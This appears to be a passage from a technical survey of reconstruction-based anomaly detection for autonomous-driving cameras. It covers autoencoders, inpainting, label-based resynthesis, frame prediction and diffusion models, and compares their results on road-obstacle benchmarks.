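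Measuring the distance to the nearest training codes, instead of to the average, would solve this case. The van closest to (3, 3) is at (3, 0), 3 units away. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) uses this distance together with the reconstructions of the neighbouring codes. A reconstruction made from a neighbour's code can't include details that only the new image contains. Denouden and colleagues had rejected nearest neighbours because searching the whole training set for every image takes too much time and memory for many applications.

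If an autoencoder reconstructs a trailer perfectly, the trailer's code must differ from a normal van's, because otherwise the decoder would output the van. But the two codes may be so close that no reasonable threshold separates them.

### Reconstructing features

A monitor can also use a small autoencoder trained to reproduce features extracted from the camera image, rather than comparing two images by their features. The network that extracts the features is frozen, so its weights no longer change. If that network responds similarly to all gravel, the autoencoder doesn't have to reproduce every stone.

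*Wild Visual Navigation* (2024) applies this idea to an outdoor robot. The autoencoder trains on features of ground the robot has crossed, so it reconstructs similar ground well and trees or sky badly. The system converts the error into a confidence between 0 and 1 that falls along a bell curve once the error exceeds its typical value. The robot needs to recognise only ground it has crossed, which is easier than a road monitor's task of accepting familiar vehicles and rejecting unfamiliar ones.

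The way a monitor adds up the feature errors matters too. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, apply the Mahalanobis idea to the residual r = z − ẑ, where z is the list of original features and ẑ its reconstruction. With Σ as the covariance of residuals on normal images, the score is

S(x) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Suppose normal residuals have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A typical normal residual is (1, 0.1) and a novel one is (0.5, 0.8). Their squared lengths are 1.01 and 0.89, so a plain error score ranks the novel image as more normal. The new score divides each squared error by the variance in its direction, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the normal image and 0.25 + 64 = 64.25 for the novel one. The novel image scores much higher because an error of 0.8 is very unusual in the second direction.

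Di Salvo and colleagues tested this on microscope images of tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The new score raised the average AUROC from 0.816 with plain error to 0.860, but a simpler linear method without an autoencoder already reached 0.850. The skin test is the closest match to detecting an unfamiliar vehicle in ordinary traffic, because the normal and novel images showed different types of lesion photographed in the same way. On that test, the new score reached only 0.592, compared with 0.509 for plain error. The score also can't detect a novel image whose features the autoencoder copies perfectly, because r is then zero.

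### Copying at the level of features

The networks of You and colleagues reconstructed features, but they still copied defects when trained on 15 kinds of product. According to *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), such copying remains the central difficulty for these methods. The paper describes three countermeasures in Dinomaly, a product-inspection system that reconstructs features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model.

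During training, Dinomaly applies dropout to its bottleneck, setting randomly chosen activations to zero. The decoder has to produce complete normal features from an incomplete code, much as earlier methods had to recover a clean image from an altered one. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) argues that this removes the need for artificial defects, which may not resemble real ones. But like Yamaç and colleagues' alterations, dropout doesn't guarantee that the decoder will change an unfamiliar object.

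Dinomaly also restricts attention, which lets each patch of the image collect information from the others. In ordinary attention, a patch can give nearly all the weight to itself and pass through unchanged. For example, if a patch has a score of 10 for itself and 0 for each of 999 others, a softmax gives it 96 per cent of the weight. Dinomaly uses linear attention, which can't concentrate the weight so heavily on one patch. If a patch had only twice the weight of each of the others, its own share would be 0.2 per cent, and the decoder would have to rely mainly on the rest of the picture. That could help flag a strange object on an ordinary road, because most of the surrounding patches are familiar.

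The third change is to compare features from several layers as a group instead of matching each layer separately. This lets the decoder's output differ more from the original when the pattern is unfamiliar. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) combines noise with a low-rank bottleneck, which limits how many independent directions can pass through. It scores an image by the largest difference at any position, so averaging doesn't hide a small defect.

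*FATE* (2026) trains small predictors to predict DINOv2 features at one layer from those at another, so they can't succeed by copying their input. But both layers' features come from the same image through the same frozen network, and a predictor that learned the general relationship between the layers would be accurate for unfamiliar objects too. *FATE* limits what the predictors can learn by training a separate set for each product category, but a street contains many categories at once.

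Comparing features can still miss familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. *Flownomaly* (2026), which also compares features patch by patch, reports a failure on an electrical cable with swapped wires. Each piece of wire looked normal on its own, so the feature differences were near zero and the anomaly map was empty. An overturned trailer could go undetected in the same way if each patch of wheel or bodywork has ordinary features.

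### Checking whether the perception network agrees

Rausch and colleagues compare the perception network's classifications of the camera image and its reconstruction. If the two classes differ, the monitor flags the image as novel. For example, an autoencoder might reconstruct an unfamiliar 3 as an 8, while the classifier assigns the original to some other class. The monitor would then flag the image even if few pixels had changed.

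They tested the check on digits, using the autoencoder with a seven-number code and a classifier that assigned a class only when its confidence was at least 99 per cent.

| Result | Pixel error | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld digits missed | 8 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Familiar digits flagged | 8 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Some of this improvement could have come from accepting more false alarms. If the pixel errors of familiar and withheld digits followed bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold until the monitor flagged 20 per cent of familiar digits would have cut the misses from 8 to about 2 per cent. With only 100 withheld digits, the test can't reliably distinguish a 2 per cent miss rate from zero.

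The strict certainty rule may explain part of the rise in false alarms. If the classifier's certainty falls from 99.5 per cent on a familiar digit to 98.5 per cent on a slightly blurred copy, the copy no longer gets a class, so the two results disagree. Rausch and colleagues consider false alarms less dangerous than misses, but at 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent means six alarms a second.

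A street image needs a more elaborate comparison, because the perception software produces a list of objects or a label for every pixel. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) describes such a comparison for trains, in which one network generates a version of the scene without obstacles and another predicts where that version and the original differ in meaning. Lis and colleagues also train a network to compare the original road image with a rebuilt one, and they criticise methods that treat every visible difference as an anomaly.

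The semantic check fails when the perception network and the autoencoder make the same mistake. If the perception network labels an overturned trailer as a truck and the autoencoder redraws it as an upright truck, both images get the same label and the monitor passes the frame, even though the images look quite different.

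## Rebuilding the scene without letting the object through

The remedies so far let an object's appearance into the network and then try to stop the network from reproducing it. A stricter approach keeps the appearance out, because a generator that receives no information about an overturned trailer can't copy it, however familiar its parts are.

Let x be an image with an object on the road, x′ the same view with the road empty, and c(x) the information about x that reaches the generator G. If c hides the object completely, then c(x) = c(x′), and G draws the same picture in both cases. The error on x therefore has a lower limit:

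‖x − G(c(x))‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖x′ − G(c(x′))‖

This bound covers any object that c hides, whereas training on altered images gives a similar bound only for the alterations used in training.

The last term is the problem, because whatever hides the object usually also hides cracks, shadows and lane markings, and G has to guess them. If G's error on the empty road is larger than the change the object makes to the image, the bound guarantees nothing, and an ordinary stretch of road may score higher than one with an object on it. These methods therefore tend to miss fewer objects but raise more false alarms, and much of their design is meant to reduce those false alarms.

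### Erasing the road and filling it in

Lis and colleagues erase a patch of road and have a second network fill the gap from its surroundings, a technique called inpainting. They use an inpainter trained on general photographs of places and do not retrain it on roads. If they erased the whole road at once, the inpainter would have no information about the road's colour or texture. They therefore take a window of 400 by 400 pixels, erase and fill only the road inside its central 200 by 200, and then move to the next window.

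Neighbouring patches overlap by 70 per cent, so the window moves 60 pixels at a time and each road pixel is filled in about 11 times. Each pixel in the final picture is a weighted average of these versions, with more weight given to patches centred closer to it.

The patches overlap because the inpainter can re-create an obstacle that a patch only partly covers. If half a cardboard box remains visible at the edge of the gap, the inpainter is likely to draw the other half. With steps of 60 pixels, any obstacle up to 140 pixels wide and high fits completely inside at least one patch, but one more than 200 pixels wide never does. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, an overturned trailer a short distance ahead could easily exceed 200 pixels, so part of it would always remain visible. Vojir and colleagues criticise the fixed window for this reason, and Lis and colleagues planned to vary the patch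 size with distance.

They tested the method on their own *Road Obstacles* images and on a subset of *Lost and Found*. One version used the true outline of the road, and the other used an outline from a segmentation network.

| Test | Source of road outline | Average precision | Normal pixels flagged when catching 95% of obstacle pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Road Obstacles*, daylight | True outline | 85.4% | 1.8% |
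| *Road Obstacles*, daylight | Segmentation | 84.7% | 2.3% |
| *Lost and Found* subset | True outline | 91.3% | 1.0% |
| *Lost and Found* subset | Segmentation | 84.8% | 99.1% |

The best rival methods had an average precision of 70.8 per cent on the first set and 71.7 per cent on the second. The 99.1 per cent arises because the segmentation network left some obstacles outside the road. In one image, it classed an obstacle beside a vehicle's shadow as background. The method doesn't search outside the road, so the only threshold that catches 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels flags nearly everything. Lis and colleagues argue that ignoring these areas is safe, because a car won't plan a path through an area it doesn't recognise as road. That is reasonable if the planner uses the same road outline, but then the monitor no longer checks the segmentation independently.

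The method worked fairly well in snow, which none of the methods had been designed for. On 55 frames of snowfall, its average precision was 54.6 per cent with the true outline, while the rival that did best in daylight fell from 70.8 to 0.7 per cent. An inpainter can take the look of an unfamiliar surface from the surrounding pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

### How much the rebuilt picture contributes

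Even a good inpainter gets markings and texture slightly wrong, so Lis and colleagues train a discrepancy network to distinguish these errors from obstacles. The network extracts features from the original and inpainted pictures, compares them and outputs a map of likely obstacles. To create training examples, they took people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs from ordinary street images and placed them on the road, at the size of small or distant obstacles.

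They also retrained the discrepancy network with different inputs and tried removing it. The figures are average precisions, with the road outline taken from segmentation.

| Comparison | *Road Obstacles* | *Lost and Found*, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Network sees original and inpainted picture | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Network sees the original twice | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Network sees original and a picture drawn from class labels | 69.9% | 75.6% |
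| No network, only pixel differences from the inpainted picture | 15.3% | 21.1% |

Average precision fell by less than three points when the network received two copies of the original image, with nothing erased. Most of the performance evidently comes from the network's learned ability to recognise things that don't belong on a road. Preventing the generator from copying the object contributes little, and a poor reconstruction gave worse results than no reconstruction.

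The method's success with a strange object therefore depends largely on how well the network generalises from its synthetic obstacles. The sharp edges of these pasted objects also made the network oversensitive to fine detail, so Lis and colleagues blurred the training images and added noise. Without the noise, the share of normal pixels flagged on *Road Obstacles* rose from 2.3 to 14.8 per cent.

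### Drawing the scene from class labels

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, hides the whole photograph from the generator, which draws a street scene using only a segmentation network's map of labels. The paper avoids ordinary autoencoders because they tended to output a lower-quality version of the image, whatever it contained. Ohgushi and colleagues describe the same arrangement of segmentation network and generator as an autoencoder whose code is the label map.

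A red car and a blue car have the same label, so the generator may draw a car in the wrong colour. The generated image differs from the original almost everywhere, so this method also needs a discrepancy network. The researchers trained it on ordinary street images in which they gave some objects random wrong labels. If a car's label becomes "vegetation", the generator draws a bush, and the discrepancy network learns to mark that area. It learns to ignore harmless differences in colour and detail by training on objects with correct labels.

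An unfamiliar object is easiest to catch when its label is badly wrong. If the segmentation network labels a lost crate as road, the generator draws asphalt where the crate should be. If the network gives different parts of the crate different labels, the generator draws a jumble of shapes.

A plausible but wrong label causes more trouble. Suppose the segmentation network labels an overturned trailer as a truck. The label map still carries the trailer's outline, and the generator fills it with something like the side of a truck. The mismatch with the original image then resembles that of a correctly labelled truck with different paintwork, which is the kind of difference the discrepancy network has learned to ignore. The monitor may therefore miss the trailer even though the generator hasn't copied it.

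The method can also flag ordinary road surfaces. A generator that has learned only from the roads in its training images gives every road a similar texture, so unusual paving can look like an anomaly. Vojir and colleagues tested the method with its better segmentation network, at the threshold that caught 95 per cent of obstacle pixels. It flagged 3 to 6 per cent of normal road pixels on two datasets but 43 to 48 per cent on two others.

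### Rebuilding only the road

JSR-Net, the system in which Vojir and colleagues compared structural similarity (SSIM) with squared error, withholds less. Its decoder works from a segmentation network's features, squeezed to four numbers at each position. Training adds two terms:

(average of 1 − SSIM over road pixels) + (average of SSIM over all other pixels)

The first term is small when the autoencoder reconstructs the road accurately, and the second is small when it reconstructs everything else poorly. The narrow code and the second term discourage copying but don't prevent it, because information about an object can still reach the decoder through the four numbers. The lower limit on the error therefore doesn't apply.

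Here too, separately requiring the decoder to reproduce the road adds less than one might expect. Averaged over four datasets, the reconstruction error alone had an average precision of 62.2 per cent, compared with 31.9 per cent for the segmentation network alone. Training a small network to combine the two gave 79.1 per cent without that requirement and 82.9 per cent with it, though the requirement also slightly increased false alarms.

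JSR-Net did much worse on a benchmark with more varied road surfaces, where its average precision was 28.1 per cent. Vojíř and Matas (2023), in *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches*, attribute this to the small code, which can't represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones at once. The old design's average precision on an extended version of the benchmark fell from 56.2 to 52.2 per cent when it was trained on a larger and more varied set of roads. They then added a richer description of each position, trained to be similar across different patches of road and different for other things. With the same varied training images, this version reached 78.5 per cent.

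Their full system, DaCUP, also uses inpainting, but to check alarms already raised. It erases each suspicious region and tries to restore it from the surroundings. A worn lane marking is easy to restore from the rest of the line, so its score drops, while a crate should not reappear. Vojíř and Matas added a simple version of this check to other detectors, tuning its threshold for each one. It cut one detector's false-alarm rate from 18.7 to 7.1 per cent and another's from 1.9 to 1.0 per cent, but did not change the rate for the method that draws scenes from labels.

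The check inherits the inpainter's limitations. On images taken from a boat, DaCUP's inpainter added things that weren't there, because it had never trained on images of the sea. Within 15 metres of the boat, the F1 score was 73.6 per cent with inpainting and 86.0 per cent without it. The check also can't help detect an object that the decoder has copied well, because DaCUP erases only regions with a high reconstruction error.

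### Predicting the next frame

A video monitor can predict the current frame from earlier ones alone. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained an autoencoder to do this and based their score on the squared difference between the predicted and actual frames.

However, once an unfamiliar object has been in view for a few frames, its appearance is in the input. Suppose a car approaches a stationary trailer at 20 metres a second, and its camera takes 30 frames a second. The car moves 0.67 metres between frames. At a distance of 40 metres, the trailer looks only 1.7 per cent larger in the next frame, so a network can predict that frame quite well by copying the last one and enlarging it slightly. The prediction error would be large mainly when the trailer first came into view, when it might be only a few pixels wide.

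Predicting several seconds ahead would keep the trailer out of the input for longer. But the network would also have to predict what every other road user would do, so ordinary traffic would produce large errors.

Bolte and colleagues accept that predictable objects will go unflagged. They define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant place that the system can't predict, and argue that a driving system can handle a strange object if it can predict what the object will do. Their score counts errors only on pixels that a segmentation network labels as people, riders or vehicles, and gives more weight to pixels near the bottom of the picture, which are usually closer to the car. A mattress labelled as road would therefore add nothing to the score. They leave unknown objects to a separate detector that examines single images.

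Prediction errors were also high wherever the picture contained fine detail, so the researchers blurred both frames before comparing them. In one demonstration video, a pedestrian who suddenly crossed the street in a bend received the highest score. A car turning off ahead and an oncoming car also scored high, though many drivers would consider both normal. No labelled collection of corner cases existed at the time, so the researchers could not report how many the system missed.

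### Destroying the object with noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To use one as a monitor, engineers train it on normal images and then mix each new image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The value ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often step 1,000. The model then removes the noise and fills in whatever the noise destroyed. Because it was trained only on normal images, it should fill in something normal.

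*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) treats the amount of noise as a bottleneck that the user can adjust after training. Almost everything passes through when there is little noise, including the unfamiliar object, but full noise blocks all of the input and the model generates an image unrelated to it.

The right amount depends on the size of the object, because noise averages out over a large area. If an object covers m pixels and is brighter than its surroundings by an amount b, its average brightness stands out from the noise by

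b · √(m · ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ))

standard deviations. Take b = 0.5 and ᾱₜ = 0.01, at which the noise is about ten times as strong as the picture. An object of 5 by 5 pixels stands out by only 0.25 and is effectively gone. One of 100 by 100 pixels still stands out by 5. Hiding the larger object takes far more noise, and by then the model has also lost the distant cars, signs and lane markings and has to make up new ones. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this a key challenge: removing the anomaly while staying faithful to the rest of the image.

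Graham and colleagues reconstruct each image from 100 levels of noise instead of choosing one. They measure each reconstruction by squared error and by a perceptual distance, scale the results using normal images, and average them. They tested this on 32-by-32-pixel images. The table gives some of their AUROCs.

| Normal images | Novel images | Plain autoencoder | MemAE | Diffusion, one noise level | Diffusion, 100 levels |
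|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| Faces | Upside-down faces | 0.532 | 0.564 | 0.781 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same kinds, upside down | 0.501 | 0.503 | 0.542 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.753 | 0.694 | 0.602 | 0.685 |

The two autoencoders copied the house numbers, which are simple pictures, better than their own normal images. Using many noise levels almost eliminated that problem. The upside-down pictures are more like an overturned trailer because they contain familiar parts in an unfamiliar position. Diffusion detected most of the inverted faces but did far worse when the normal images were as varied as CIFAR-10. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.632 catches about 12 per cent of novel images at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Admittedly, some CIFAR-10 pictures, such as an aeroplane in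 the sky, look much the same either way up.

The method is also slow. Even with a fast sampling technique, each image takes 5,050 runs of the network, or about 150,000 a second for a camera running at 30 frames a second. *Dynamic Addition of Noise in a Diffusion Model for Anomaly Detection* (2024) instead picks one noise level for each image, based on a first estimate of the anomaly. That should take less computation, but an object missing from the first estimate may get too little noise to remove it.

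*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) adapted diffusion to road scenes by adding noise to a segmentation network's features instead of to the image. The team first tried the usual convolutional denoiser, which uses neighbouring positions. The method then often flagged the edges of an unfamiliar object but not the inside, because the denoiser could restore the damaged features from those around them, much as an inpainting model completes a half-covered box. Average precision on a set of 60 road images was 67.3 per cent with this denoiser and 84.7 per cent with one that processed each position separately.

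They also found that rebuilding the features was unnecessary. The denoiser first estimates the noise that was added, and on unfamiliar features its estimate tends to point in the wrong direction. Scoring that error directly gave an average precision of 86.7 per cent in a single step. Full reconstruction gave 84.6 per cent at its best noise level and 52.5 per cent at the lowest.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

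The main public benchmark is SegmentMeIfYouCan, which uses real images and keeps its test labels private. *Segment Me If You Can* (Chan, Lis and colleagues) describes two tracks. Methods must detect anything outside the standard street classes, wherever it appears, in the anomaly track, and anything on the road that isn't drivable surface in the obstacle track. The table shows obstacle track results. The first seven are from Vojíř and Matas, and the last three are from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026).

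| Method | Rebuilds the image? | Average precision | Normal pixels flagged when catching 95% of obstacle pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | Road only | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| Drawing from labels | Yes | 37.7% | 4.7% |
| Road inpainting | Road only | 54.1% | 47.1% |
| SynBoost | Yes | 71.3% | 3.2% |
| DaCUP | Road only | 81.5% | 1.1% |
| Maximized Entropy | No | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| NFlowJS | No | 85.6% | 0.4% |
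| LARAD | No | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| OoDDINO | No | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| MultiShiftSeg | No | 95.3% | 0.07% |

SynBoost, from *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, combines an image generated from labels with the segmentation network's uncertainty. Methods that don't rebuild the image mostly look for areas where a segmentation network's uncertainty is high or where no known class fits. *OoDDINO* (2025) adds an object detector to set different thresholds for objects and background. On the anomaly track, LARAD leads the list of 11 methods that Mu and colleagues compiled in July 2026, with an average precision of 96.6 per cent. None of the 11 rebuilds the scene. JSR-Net's average precision on the same track is 33.6 per cent, according to Galesso and colleagues.

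Part of this gap comes from training data rather than reconstruction. LARAD starts from a large vision model trained on far more images than the older systems had, and several of the leading methods train on examples of outliers. A fairer comparison is between systems published in 2021. Maximized Entropy and NFlowJS, which don't rebuild the image, were already about 14 points ahead of SynBoost. Small gaps between the top systems are less meaningful because the anomaly track has only 100 test images and the obstacle track has 327.

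Mu and colleagues also describe reconstruction as requiring too much computation for practical use. Vojíř and Matas's timings support this for some systems but not all. On the same graphics card, SynBoost took 1.62 seconds per image, DaCUP 0.80 and drawing from labels 0.65, while Maximized Entropy took 0.43. JSR-Net was the fastest at 0.09 seconds, which is still too slow for 30 frames a second.

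According to Mu and colleagues, most of the newer detectors react to unusual texture and can miss a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. LARAD therefore trains on more than 6,000 images in which objects from the background have been moved onto the road, a technique Lis and colleagues had used to train their discrepancy network. The emphasis on layout seems to make LARAD worse at detecting small obstacles. On *Lost and Found* images, its average precision was 77.8 per cent, compared with 93.6 per cent for a method called PixOOD.
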